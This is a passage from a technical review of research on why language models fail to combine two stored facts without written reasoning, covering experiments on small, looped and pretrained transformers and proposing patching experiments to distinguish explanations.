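Venuto and Venuto made isolated facts usable without looping, by changing how they presented the facts to an ordinary 8-layer transformer. They used a smaller world of 200 entities and 20 relations, with 12.6 two-hop examples per practised fact. They presented each fact both in the usual way and with a meaningless placeholder in the input, which moved the fact's relation to the position that the second relation has in a two-hop question.

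The model still never saw an isolated fact in a two-hop example. But after long training, it answered all the questions built from isolated facts, whereas it had answered almost none when it saw the facts only in the usual position. An ordinary eight-layer transformer can therefore do both lookups, even with facts it has never combined, so a shortage of layers can't explain the original failure.

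Leaving out parts of this training gave three further results:

- When only the isolated facts appeared in the new position, and not the practised ones, the model again failed on questions built from isolated facts.
- When all the practised facts but only some of the isolated ones appeared there, accuracy rose only part of the way. In a test with the larger world that Wang and colleagues used, this partial exposure wasn't enough to produce generalization.
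- When Venuto and Venuto removed all two-hop examples, the model couldn't combine even the practised facts.

The second result comes close to testing whether the facts are absent or just unusable. Practice with all the practised facts and some of the isolated ones brought only partial improvement, which suggests that each fact needs its own exposure. This fits better with the late layers lacking the facts, because a model that only needed to learn how to use facts in a new position might have managed the remaining isolated facts too. To be sure, we would need to know whether the model succeeded only on facts it had seen in the new position.

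The first result is harder to explain by storage alone, since the model had seen every isolated fact in the second-hop position and still couldn't use it. This may be because these examples name the entity, so the lower layers can look up the answer and the upper layers don't have to learn the fact. Venuto and Venuto hypothesise that the practised facts link the new format to two-hop questions, because they appear in both. This link may lead the model to process everything in that format in the same way, including the isolated facts.

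The researchers also tried the "identity bridge", which trains the model to map each bridge entity to itself. This was an earlier remedy for the mismatch between the bridge entity as an output and as an input. It had worked on a simpler task without any two-hop examples, but it produced no generalization on this harder one.

### When the fact is there and the model still fails

A looped transformer is well suited to studying facts that a model has learned but can't use, because every pass has access to the same stored facts. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained one on two separate worlds, each with 500 entities and 5,000 facts. The model learned all the individual facts from both worlds, but its training included 10,000 two-hop examples from the first and none from the second.

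The looped model answered 71.1% of new two-hop questions about the first world but only 8.3% of those about the second. Missing facts can't easily explain this. The model answered every single-hop question correctly after one pass, so the weights it reused in the second pass contained all the facts. It had also completed the first hop, since the logit lens showed a probability of almost 1 for the correct bridge entity after the first pass in both worlds.

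The difficulty was the form of the bridge. Its state after the first pass had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vector that the model uses when the same entity appears in the input. Fu and colleagues therefore moved the state towards that vector between the two passes:

$$h \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,h + \alpha\,\text{Norm}(W[b_{\max}])$$

Here $h$ is the state at the first relation, $b_{\max}$ is the entity that already has the highest score at that state, $W[b_{\max}]$ is that entity's input vector, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. The researchers didn't train the model further or give it the correct bridge. With $\alpha = 0.1$, accuracy on the second world rose from 8.3% to 25.9%. With $\alpha$ at about 0.5, accuracy on both worlds was close to 100%.

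This is strong evidence that a model can store both facts in the right place and identify the bridge, but still fail because the second lookup can't use the bridge in its current form.

This doesn't show that ordinary transformers fail for the same reason. The looped model in "Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough" did much better, with 84% accuracy on two isolated facts. Part of the difference probably comes from the tests. In that study, an entity with an isolated fact usually served as a bridge in other training examples. In the test by Fu and colleagues, entities from the second world never did, so nothing in training pushed the model to represent them in a form the second pass could use.

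Other looped models also do better than ordinary ones on this kind of task. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) trained a 4-layer block that runs up to eight times, using about the same amounts of data as Wang and colleagues, and reports that sharing weights was enough for the model to combine facts it had not combined in training. But in "Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough", looped models with more layers generalized better, and a 4-layer version reached only about 10% on questions with two isolated facts. For looping, that paper mentions 80% and 60% as well as the 97% and 84% in the table for questions with an isolated first fact; the lower figures are perhaps from a smaller model. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) warns that a model with shared weights may transfer its reasoning to new facts less well than its results on familiar ones suggest.

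Fu and colleagues built their correction into a new architecture, DiscoLoop, which passes both the hidden state and a cleaned-up entity vector from one loop to the next. It reached nearly perfect accuracy on two-hop tasks with less training. Written reasoning also passes on the bridge entity, as an input token. "Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough" cites a 2025 study by Xinhao Yao and colleagues in which training with written steps raised accuracy on two isolated facts to nearly 100%.

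### Teaching invented facts to a pretrained model

Results from models trained from scratch on three-word strings may not apply to models trained on much of the internet. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans therefore taught invented facts to four pretrained models from 2024: Llama 3 8B Instruct, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

Researchers made up 693 chains of facts about marriages and birthplaces. In one, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data included both facts from every chain, each worded 30 ways. For 450 chains, it also included the two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", answered both directly and with written reasoning. The researchers used the other 243 to test whether the models could combine facts learned separately.

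All four models learned the single facts and usually answered the new two-hop questions correctly when they wrote out their reasoning. When they had to answer directly, they did no better than chance. For the two open models, the researchers could also measure the probability of the right answer, which was about the same as that of a randomly chosen answer from another question.

Llama did answer some two-hop questions directly when both facts in a chain appeared in the same training document. It still answered some when the researchers separated the two facts with extra details about the two people or with facts about three other chains, though the other chains made it less accurate. With facts about ten other chains in between, its accuracy fell to chance, although it still assigned more probability to the right answers than to random ones.

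A model could pass the same-document test without making two hops because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model that sees "Russ" and "Showing" in one document can learn to connect them directly. Llama also succeeded without extra training when the prompt contained both facts, but it could then use attention to read them from the prompt and didn't need to look up either one in its weights.

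### Putting each fact in the right layers

Balesni and colleagues also tested the storage explanation directly. They trained Llama 3 8B in three stages:

1. It learned the first-hop facts, such as Russ's marriage, while only layers 0 to 12 could change.
2. It learned the second-hop facts, such as Hay's birthplace, while only layers 12 to 24 could change.
3. It learned to answer two-hop questions while all layers could change.

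They ran through these stages twice, so that training on one group of facts wouldn't erase the others. If the only problem was that later layers lacked the second fact, the training should have produced many correct answers. But two-hop performance stayed close to chance. The only sign of improvement was a slight increase in the probability given to the right answers.

This is the most direct evidence against the hypothesis from a pretrained model, but the experiment has weaknesses. Training in stages made the model worse at recalling the single facts, so it didn't reliably know both halves of every chain. The third stage could have moved facts to other layers. Most importantly, the later layers learned Hay's birthplace from questions that contained Hay's name. By layer 12, the early layers had processed that name and may have added features to it. In the two-hop question, the model would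 have to produce an equally useful representation of Hay from "Russ's spouse".

Another experiment suggests that the model failed even earlier, at identifying the bridge entity. Balesni and colleagues added a training objective that rewarded Llama for representing this entity at layer 10, at the last token of its description. Llama learned to do this for chains whose two-hop questions it had seen, but for new chains, measures of how well the state represented the bridge stayed close to chance. If the model also failed to identify Hay in the layer-by-layer experiment, the later layers had no entity to look up, whatever facts they contained.

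The result therefore suggests that a missing second fact isn't the whole problem. It doesn't show that the later layers could use the facts they had learned, because the researchers didn't supply a representation of Hay that those layers were known to recognize.

Balesni and colleagues also argue that the order in which facts are stored across layers can't be the only obstacle. If it were, and each fact sat at one random depth in the network, models should answer about half of two-hop questions, because the first fact would come before the second about half the time. They should do better than that if they store some facts in several places. Their accuracy is instead at chance, which is far below half.

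The argument holds only if the model spreads facts randomly over its layers. In the small transformers, single-hop training put every lookup in the lower layers, so the second fact was never available in the later layers, where the second hop takes place. If Llama stores new facts at similar depths, we should expect a result close to zero, not 50%.

### One invented fact and one natural fact

In their last experiment, Balesni and colleagues invented only the first fact. They taught Llama 3 8B, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. The model had to supply the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from its original training.

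Across 17 sets of invented facts, Llama recalled the first fact more than 99% of the time and the second about 65% of the time. It answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly without writing out the steps, well above chance. Because Hassan-Virtanen doesn't exist, Llama can't have learned a connection between her and Odersky from its pretraining data. This is some of the best evidence that a pretrained model can combine two facts without writing out the steps.

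The test builds on a design from *Extractive Structures Learned in Pretraining Enable Generalization on Finetuned Facts* by Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2025). According to Balesni and colleagues, that paper covered only one kind of link, such as between a person and a city. As the title indicates, Feng and colleagues attribute generalization on finetuned facts to structures the model learned in pretraining. On that view, the model can use a new first fact because it can already do the second hop.

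Balesni and colleagues found the success surprising and left the explanation to future work, but the result matches the pattern in the small transformers. Those models could use an isolated first fact if they had been trained to use the second fact as a second step. Llama's training may have required it to recall Scala's creator in many contexts, including some where the text implied Scala without naming it, but had never required it to use Hay's birthplace as a second step.

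The bridge entities also differ. Scala appears in a huge number of Llama's training documents, so Llama may represent it similarly whether the name is in the prompt or Llama has to infer it. Llama learned only a few invented facts about Hay. The success with Scala therefore fits both the explanation that the later layers hold the second fact and the explanation that they can use the bridge entity.

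It would help to reverse the design by keeping a natural first fact and inventing the second. For example, researchers could teach the model a made-up favourite food for Yoko Ono and then ask for the favourite food of John Lennon's wife. If a model can use a fact in the second step only after practice using it there, it should usually fail this test, even though Ono is a familiar entity. Balesni and colleagues conclude that models can combine separately learned facts as long as one is natural, but they tested only cases where the first fact was invented and the second was natural.

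### How much practice does ordinary training provide?

The explanation based on practice depends on how often a model has to combine facts in training, which strongly affected how quickly the small transformers learned. With 18 two-hop examples per practised fact, Wang and colleagues' model answered 96.7% of new combinations before it had finished learning its training examples. With this ratio fixed, the total amount of data made little difference.

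According to "Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough", their results show a threshold of about 5.4 examples per fact, below which grokking doesn't occur. The invented chains in Balesni and colleagues' study had one two-hop question for every two practised facts, a ratio of 0.5. The researchers acknowledge that this may have given the models too little reason to learn a general method. The models' complete failure with two invented facts may therefore be due as much to a shortage of two-hop training examples as to any limit on what the late layers can do.

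The same paper cites an estimate by Abramov and colleagues (2025) that the ratio is also about 0.5 in 2WikiMultiHopQA, a common set of multi-hop questions about real facts. Abramov and colleagues added facts and examples until the ratio reached 6.25. Their model learned to answer new combinations of practised facts, but still failed when both facts were isolated. For the natural-language results in the table, the researchers likewise had to select an unusually dense group of facts, centred on 100 well-connected people. Those results show that looping can work with real facts in ordinary wording, but ordinary training text may contain far fewer useful combinations.

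Even when a question requires only one fact, training can affect whether a model that has memorized the fact can answer. In *Physics of Language Models* (2023), models memorized the biographies of 100,000 invented people almost perfectly. The researchers then trained the models to answer questions about half of these people, but accuracy on the other half was close to zero. Accuracy improved when the original data presented the facts in more varied ways. *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers* (2025) derives a similar result mathematically for a very simple model. The model can store a fact but be unable to answer a question about it if later training covers too few of the ways the original text expressed its facts.

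*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) calls facts "inert" if a model can recall them but can't use them to make inferences in a given task. How easily a simple linear method could read a fact from the model before fine-tuning was a better predictor of whether the fact would support such inferences than whether the model could recall it. The inferences in that study are guesses from one case to a similar one, not two-hop questions, but the finding is another reason to doubt that a model that can state a fact can also use it in a two-hop question.

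## Do larger, deeper and newer models fail less?

Most experiments on the internal workings of models used ones with 13 billion parameters or fewer, and the best current models are far larger. If late layers lack facts, a bigger model might fail less often, because it has room for more copies of each fact and often has more layers left once it has identified the bridge entity. But a bigger model should also represent the bridge more clearly and recall facts more strongly, so a falling failure rate wouldn't favour any one explanation. Knowing which changes help is more useful. Newer models can answer some questions that older ones couldn't, but large open models still fail many two-hop questions, and extra layers don't seem to be the main source of progress.

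### Recent scores

In a 2026 post on the LessWrong forum, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described testing whether recent models can combine two or three facts without written reasoning. One question was "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The bridge is the number 86, and the answer is radon. Few texts are likely to mention Tesla and radon together, so a model probably can't answer from a learned association. A model that guessed at random among elements 40 to 100 would be right less than 2% of the time.

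When the models had to answer immediately, Gemini 3 Pro got 60% of the two-hop questions right and 34% of the three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 got 31% and 7%. It did better than the newer Opus 4.5, so the latest model in a series isn't always the best at these questions.

Gemini scored 34% on three-hop questions when Greenblatt added 300 counting tokens ("1 2 3" and so on), but only 18% without them, according to *Reading Between the Dots*. The tokens may have raised its two-hop score too. Results for one kind of bridge also may not apply to others, since Yang and colleagues found in 2024 that the best models usually succeeded when the bridge was a country and rarely when it was a year.

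*ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested three large open models, one each from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, with their reasoning switched off. Questions such as "In what year was the director of Jaws born?" came from Wikidata, and each counted only if the model had correctly answered every single-hop question in the chain. The models got 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions right, but none got more than 12% of the four-hop questions right.

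These models failed between 36% and 63% of the two-hop questions whose facts they knew. GPT-J, from 2021, failed 56% of such questions in the counts from Liu and colleagues. The questions were different, so these figures don't show that five years of progress achieved nothing. For example, Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which Wikidata directly linked the source to the target. By contrast, the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 answered 12 of the 20 famous chains in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*. The choice of questions can matter as much as a thousandfold difference in size, so only comparisons on the same questions are much use for judging the effect of scale.

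One such comparison gives no sign that size helps. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* trained GPT-2 models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters on the same invented biographies. For people who had never appeared in a combined context, all three models recalled single facts at least 93% of the time but answered only about 1% of two-hop questions correctly. The paper argues that adding parameters cannot make up for a missing training signal. Its models are too small to settle that, but the result fits the earlier finding that practice with a fact matters. Frontier models may do better partly because their training data gives them more of that practice.

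### The same questions with the facts supplied

Detkov and colleagues also put the facts in the prompt. They replaced every entity with an invented name, so the model couldn't answer from memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains with the same relations. All three models then answered 100% of the two-hop questions and at least 94% of the three-hop questions correctly.

This counts against the idea that models run out of layers. If a model can follow three links before it produces its answer, it has enough layers for some three-step computations. Models seem to start failing when they have to recall the facts from their own weights, as the missing-knowledge hypothesis predicts. But we would also expect this if models recall facts too weakly, or can't use a bridge entity to look anything up unless it is written out.

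But following a link in a prompt may take far fewer layers than recalling a fact. Attention can find the invented name and copy what comes after it, whereas recalling a fact about Lennon means first building up his features and then extracting the right one. A model could therefore have enough layers to follow three links in a prompt but too few to recall two facts in sequence.

Smaller models struggle even when they don't have to recall any facts. A 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* tested models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The prompt gave three people's birth years, matched each person with someone else born in the same year, and asked when one of those others was born. The 8-billion-parameter transformers scored about 50%, compared with 33.3% for guessing among the three years, and lost most of that advantage when the researchers added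 500 tokens of background text. Since the prompt contained all the facts, some failures in small models may have nothing to do with where facts are stored.

### Do models use their extra layers?

Larger models aren't always deeper, because much of the growth has gone into making them wider. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2 has a trillion, but each has about 60 layers, while Llama 3 70B has 80.

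In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) asked whether harder questions make a model use more of its layers. They skipped one layer at a time, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, and measured how much the computation in later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half changed it a lot. Skipping one in the second half still affected the word the model was about to produce, but had little effect on the layers after it or on later words. They conclude that the second half mostly adjusts the probabilities of the next word.

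They then summarized each question with a "depth score":

$$d = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \,\frac{e_\ell}{\sum_m e_m}$$

Here $e_\ell$ is the effect of skipping layer $\ell$ on later layers at later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by this effect, so it rises if a model relies more on its upper layers. Questions with more hops didn't score higher, although they should have if each extra hop needed further layers. The score also stayed flat as maths problems got harder.

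This is weaker evidence about two-hop questions than it looks. The score counts only effects on *later* tokens, but the second hop is supposed to happen at "is", just before the answer. If the late layers at "is" turn Lennon into Ono, they change the next word, and the score mostly misses that change. The sample was also small, with 20 questions for each number of hops. If Llama never carried out the extra hops, we would expect a flat score anyway, so the flat score could reflect why models fail long questions rather than how they answer them.

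In their other experiment, which bears more directly on depth, Csordás and colleagues trained linear maps to predict the hidden states of Qwen2.5 14B from those of the much shallower Qwen2.5 1.5B, for every pair of layers. The maps predicted best between layers at the same relative depth, such as those halfway up each model. They take this to mean that the deeper model spreads the same computation over more layers instead of adding new steps at the end.

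Biran and colleagues' measurements fit this well. In the successful runs where Patchscopes found the bridge entity at "is", it first appeared about 45% of the way up Llama 3 8B and 44% of the way up Llama 3 70B. The larger model has about 45 layers left at that point and the smaller one 18, but if every step takes proportionally more layers, the extra layers don't leave room for more steps. This would explain how a much deeper model could still start the second step too late.

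Transformers don't have to work this way. When Csordás and colleagues trained models from scratch on maths problems, later steps did use deeper layers, most clearly in a model that reuses its layers.

### Repeating the question

Greenblatt found that an easier way to raise scores is to repeat the question or put filler tokens, such as dots or numbers, between the question and the answer. This didn't help older models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) notes that Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when answering directly.

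*Reading Between the Dots* found gains with filler in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 as well. One set of questions asked for a letter in the name of a place or element, such as the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana. DeepSeek V3's accuracy on these rose from 61% to 70%, and Kimi K2's from 69% to 75%. On systems of equations, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 31% to 61%.

Filler adds positions, which the model can process in parallel, but no layers. Each dot after the question can attend to the whole question. Filler placed before the question didn't help. Repeating the question has a similar advantage. In "Mozart's mother's spouse", the first "Mozart" comes before both relations and can't attend to them, but the "Mozart" in the second copy can.

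The models do use these filler positions. In DeepSeek V3, adding filler cut the answer position's attention to the question at layer 40 from 15.8% to between 3% and 4%, and much of its attention went to the filler instead. The researchers also copied what the model had stored at the dots for one question into its run on another. On questions that added a number to a recalled fact, this moved the first question's answer from about 96th place to 11th.

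Suppose again that the missing-knowledge hypothesis is right, so that only layer 8 can look up Lennon's wife, and that Lennon first appears in layer 20. Adding three hundred filler dots won't help, because layer 8 at every dot can read only the output of layer 7, which doesn't yet include Lennon. So if filler corrects the answer, either some layer after Lennon appears can look up his wife, or the extra positions let the model identify Lennon in a much earlier layer.

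The first possibility contradicts the hypothesis for that question and suggests that recall was too weak, since many positions could each contribute a little. The second is compatible with the hypothesis, especially for repeats, where the model processes the source entity again with more of the question in context. Choosing between them would require checking whether the bridge appears in an earlier layer when filler is present. *Reading Between the Dots* comes closest to this check, but it uses equations. Their intermediate values appeared in the same order of depth with and without filler, though with filler they were spread across the dots. This gives little reason to think that filler works by rearranging the layers, but equations don't require any stored facts.

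Even with filler, DeepSeek V3 missed 30% of the letter questions, and a fact could be missing in those cases.

### A jump with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shows the largest improvement reported in 2026. Rohan Subramani wrote 24 multi-hop prompts and ran each at least 20 times on Astra and on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, telling both models to answer immediately. OpenAI's interface showed no reasoning tokens in any run. Astra did at least as well as Sol on every prompt. Subramani estimates that Astra can handle up to roughly four or five hops when some facts are fairly obscure, compared with two or three for Sol.

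Four of his prompts ask for the element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A city's airport is named after the inventor, and the prompts differ only in how they identify that city.

| How the prompt identifies the city | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade, by name | 100% | 30% |
| The farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, but on the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
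| The same, but on the longest river through Einstein's birth city | 20% | 0% |

Replacing "the Danube" with "the river through Ulm" lowers Astra's score only slightly, but then replacing "Ulm" with "Einstein's birth city" lowers it by 42 points, even though his birthplace is well known. Astra may find each step easy and still fail when a question requires too many of them. Subramani calls his study unsystematic and doesn't report testing each fact separately, so some of Sol's failures could be due to facts it doesn't know.

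A broader test found a trend in the same direction. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra, without written reasoning, succeeds half the time on tasks that would probably take a person 15 to 40 minutes. It found clear gains on tasks that require sequential steps, including multi-hop lookups. In a post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt had estimated 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 on maths problems, with the figure doubling every nine months. The difference is large, although the two figures come from different tasks and Opus 4.5 estimated the human times that Greenblatt used.

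Astra may also differ from earlier models in being a looped transformer, according to reports covered by Fortune (2026). Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to retrieve facts from its early layers, which is close to what the missing-knowledge hypothesis would predict. He also believes that Astra's total depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, in which case depth alone couldn't easily explain the jump.

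The argument rests on an architecture that OpenAI's rivals and critics can't inspect. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, warns that the original report may have misunderstood the technique. He also points out that looping adds hidden computation just as ordinary layers do, and that a larger model would have a similar effect. Astra surely differs from Sol in its training too. Without a version of Astra that has the same training but no loops, we can't tell from Astra's scores whether a second pass supplied missing facts.

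### One answer traced inside a deployed model

We know least about the failures of the strongest models, such as Astra, Gemini and Claude. Outside researchers can't run layer tests on them because the companies don't release the weights, and an interface that returns only text doesn't give access to the hidden states.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found that "Dallas" activated internal features representing Texas, which combined with features for the idea of a capital to favour "Austin". When they replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the Texas features to reach its answer, and it shows that a deployed model can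 take two steps in the expected order. They also found a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, so even here the model didn't rely on the two steps alone.

We can't tell from a single success how often that pathway works or where it fails. Dallas, Texas and Austin appear together very often in text, so we'd expect the model to represent Texas clearly and to have had plenty of training on the second hop, from Texas to Austin. To learn why Claude fails, Anthropic would have to trace questions it gets wrong even though it can recall both facts separately, and compare them with similar questions it gets right. Outsiders can make that comparison only in open models such as DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

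## Which experiments would tell the explanations apart?

Researchers could tell the explanations apart by running several experiments on the same failed two-hop questions. The table shows what each explanation predicts for five such experiments, using the *Imagine* question as the example.

| Explanation | Insert a clear Lennon at "is" | Repeat late or early layers | Strengthen Lennon at the same layer | Suppress "John Lennon" as an answer | Teach the fact to late layers only |
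|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late layers lack the fact | Works only before Lennon normally arrives | Only early layers help | No repair | Ono still loses | Repairs only the facts taught |
| Late layers have the fact but can't use it | Works on arrival if the form is right | Early layers may help | No repair | Ono still loses | Also repairs facts not taught |
| Too few layers remain | Works only before Lennon normally arrives | Both help | No repair | Ono still loses | No firm prediction |
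| Lennon never reaches "is" | Works, even in fairly late layers | Little help | Nothing to strengthen | Ono still loses | No repair |
| Lennon arrives too weakly | Works on arrival | Both may help | Repairs | Ono usually still loses | No firm prediction |
| A wrong answer outweighs Ono | Ono gains but may still lose | No firm prediction | May make it worse | Ono wins | May repair the facts taught |
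| The model doesn't work in steps | Arrival doesn't predict success | No firm prediction | Little effect | No firm prediction | No firm prediction |

Researchers have run parts of the five proposed experiments, but apparently nobody has run any of them in full on a pretrained model's two-hop failures.

The last row needs a separate check, because the five experiments assume that the model looks for a bridge entity. Yao and colleagues describe one way to do this, which is to edit the first fact so that *Imagine* has a different performer and see whether the two-hop answer changes to that person's spouse. If the model relies on an association between *Imagine* and Ono, it should keep answering "Yoko Ono".

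Researchers would have to repeat this check for each model and type of question. In *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, the small transformer's answer became readable early in training, before the bridge entity had clearly formed. The paper concludes that the model had memorized its answers at that stage. Later in training, the model identified the bridge first.

### Does the bridge arrive before the deadline?

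If the missing-knowledge hypothesis is right, there is a last layer at which information about Lennon can reach the token "is" and still lead the model to answer "Ono". The information should arrive by that layer when the model answers correctly, and after it when the model fails.

Researchers could find the deadline with a question that has the same second relation but a different bridge, such as "The spouse of the performer of Thriller is". They would replace the representation of Michael Jackson with that of John Lennon in the model's state at "is", one layer at a time. The deadline is the last layer at which this replacement makes the model answer "Yoko Ono".

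They shouldn't replace the whole state, because it also has to carry the relation "spouse". Nor should they take Lennon from "The spouse of John Lennon is", since in the upper layers that state may already contain the answer. It would be safer to average the states of "is" over questions about Lennon's birthplace, band and so on, do the same for Jackson, and add the difference:

$$\hat{h}^{\ell} = h^{\ell} + \bar{h}^{\ell}_{\text{Lennon}} - \bar{h}^{\ell}_{\text{Jackson}}$$

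Here $h^{\ell}$ is the state of "is" after layer $\ell$ in the *Thriller* question, and the bars mark averages. No question in the averages asks about a spouse, and nothing in the *Thriller* question should lead the model to represent Ono. If the model answers "Yoko Ono", it probably looked her up after the insertion. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* took a similar precaution when it swapped bridge entities. It also replaced the state at the second relation with one from a question that had a different answer.

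The inserted representation of Lennon may still contain too much of the answer. If it is averaged from runs where Lennon has been present for ten layers, the model may have already added features that point to Ono. Researchers should therefore compare it with a representation from runs where Lennon has only just become readable. If only the one with the added features works in late layers, those layers can finish the lookup but can't build the features it requires.

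Measuring the deadline in another question also gives every route to Lennon the same deadline. The "inconsistent" failures, where the same second hop works in another question, are ideal for comparing routes. If the hypothesis is right, Lennon should arrive after the deadline in the *Imagine* run and before it in the run about the author of *In His Own Write*.

Yao and colleagues have already swapped bridge entities at the end of two-hop questions, but they report only one success rate per model. To find the last layer at which a swap still works, they would need a success rate for each layer.

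Lepori and colleagues came closer to finding a layer by which the model must interpret a word, using their questions about whether a "bank" is a geographical feature. They blocked attention in Gemma 2 9B, five layers at a time. Blocking attention to the clue (the fishing rod) lowered accuracy, and blocking attention to the irrelevant sentences raised it, but only in about the first half of the network. With the logit lens, they could distinguish successes from failures starting around layer 20. So the model seems to stop using context to interpret "bank" about halfway through its layers.

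They also took the state of "bank" from a prompt without irrelevant sentences and inserted it at the same layer of a prompt that had them. Accuracy rose on all three of their question sets. But they tried only layers in the lower half of the network and counted a question as repaired if any of those layers worked, so the experiment doesn't show the latest layer at which the insertion would still work for each question.

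### An example with invented counts

Suppose researchers measure the deadline and the arrival layer for 100 failures and 100 successes in a 32-layer model. The counts in this table are invented.

| Result | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge arrives by the deadline | 35 | 78 |
| Bridge arrives after the deadline | 25 | 5 |
| Bridge never detectable at "is" | 30 | 12 |
| Inserting the bridge doesn't work at any layer | 10 | 5 |

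In this example, late arrival explains at most 25 of the failures. The true number is probably lower, because the bridge also seems to arrive late in five successes. In those five, the measurement may be wrong or the model may have used a shortcut. If such cases are as common among the failures, late arrival explains about 20 of them.

In another 35 failures, the bridge arrived in time, so something else must have gone wrong. The bridge may have been too weak, for example, or in a form the later layers couldn't use. In 30 failures, the bridge may never have reached "is", but since the tool also missed it in 12 successes, some of those 30 are probably detection errors. The remaining 10 are hard to interpret because the inserted state may have been a poor copy of the bridge.

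If late arrival caused most failures, the count of 25 would have to be well above 50.

For each question, researchers should compare the layer where the bridge arrives with the deadline layer and report the gap. If the deadline is layer 16, detecting the bridge at layer 17 is weak evidence that it arrived too late, because the detection tool can easily be wrong by one layer. Detecting it at layer 24 is much stronger evidence.

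### Missing facts or too few layers?

When a model identifies the bridge entity too late to answer the question, the remaining layers may lack the second fact, or there may be too few of them to finish looking it up. Ordinary back-patching can't distinguish these explanations, because copying a hidden state back to an earlier layer gives the model both extra processing and access to the early layers.

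Researchers could tell the explanations apart by repeating the same number of layers from different parts of the network. Both modified runs below start from the hidden state of the token "is" after layer 24.

| Run | Layers that process "is", in order | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1–32 | 32 |
| Late layers repeated | 1–24, 17–24, 25–32 | 40 |
| Early layers repeated | 1–24, 5–12, 25–32 | 40 |

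The run that repeats late layers uses ordinary back-patching between two late layers. In the run that repeats early layers, the researchers move the state a second time, from the output of layer 12 to the input of layer 25. The state still contains what layers 13 to 24 added on the first pass, so this second move is less disruptive than it sounds.

If the model only needed more computation, repeating either the early or the late layers should repair the failure. If it needed something that only the early layers contain, repeating the late ones shouldn't help. Suppose that among the 25 late arrivals in the invented example, both runs repair 6, only the early repeat repairs 11, only the late repeat repairs 2, and neither repairs the other 6. The 11 repaired only by the early repeat would be the best candidates for a fact missing from the late layers.

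Early layers could also help by strengthening the model's representation of Lennon or changing its form. To check whether they supply the fact itself, researchers could edit layers 5 to 12 to link Lennon to a different spouse, then repeat those layers as before. If the repaired answer changes to the false name, those layers supplied the fact. If it doesn't change, the result is inconclusive, because such edits often have no effect when the model has to infer the entity.

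*Auto-Patching* similarly kept the number of layers constant, moving states between layers five apart while varying the source layer. Accuracy was highest with a source around layers 10 to 12, then declined. In a separate experiment, accuracy at first rose as the distance between the two layers grew. The peak may have occurred because middle layers were the most useful to patch, but the contents of the states also change from layer to layer and could explain it equally well. Starting both runs from the same state, as in the table, would remove that problem.

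### Is a repair more than luck?

Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers worked. A stricter experiment would choose the pair using half of the questions and test it once on the other half. If different questions need different pairs, researchers could set a rule in advance, such as taking the state four layers after the bridge arrives and copying it into layer 6.

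Researchers should also patch in states from unrelated questions, using the same layers and the same number of attempts. If back-patching repaired 40 of 100 failures and unrelated states repaired 25, back-patching would have an advantage of only 15 percentage points over an arbitrary disturbance of similar size.

Researchers could also take a late-layer state from a question with the same bridge but a different answer, such as "The birthplace of the performer of Imagine is", and copy it into an early layer of the failed spouse question. If the model then answers "Yoko Ono", the copied state probably identified Lennon, and the model looked up his wife afterwards. If it answers "Liverpool", the copied state already contained the birthplace.

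None of these controls shows whether Lennon was too weak to begin with. For that, researchers could strengthen him without moving the state to another layer:

$$\hat{h}^{\ell} = h^{\ell} + \beta\left(\bar{h}^{\ell}_{\text{Lennon}} - \bar{h}^{\ell}_{\text{others}}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength and "others" are people who appear as bridges in similar questions. Multiplying the whole state by two wouldn't do, because current transformers rescale the state before each attention and MLP step, which removes most of the effect.

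If strengthening the model's representation of Lennon repairs as many failures as back-patching does, the model didn't need its early layers to answer those questions. The researchers would still have to check that this doesn't make "Yoko Ono" more likely regardless of the question. They could do so by strengthening the representation by the same amount on questions about Lennon's birthplace.

### Would Ono win without Lennon?

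If the model fails because Lennon outscores Ono, then Ono should become its top answer when Lennon is excluded. The simplest way to test this is to check whether Ono ranks second in the model's final scores, which researchers can do without intervening in the model.

Suppose the scores are 14 for John Lennon, 13 for Paul McCartney and 12 for Yoko Ono. Without Lennon, the model would still be wrong, because it would answer "Paul McCartney", so competition from the bridge entity, Lennon, is not enough to explain the error.

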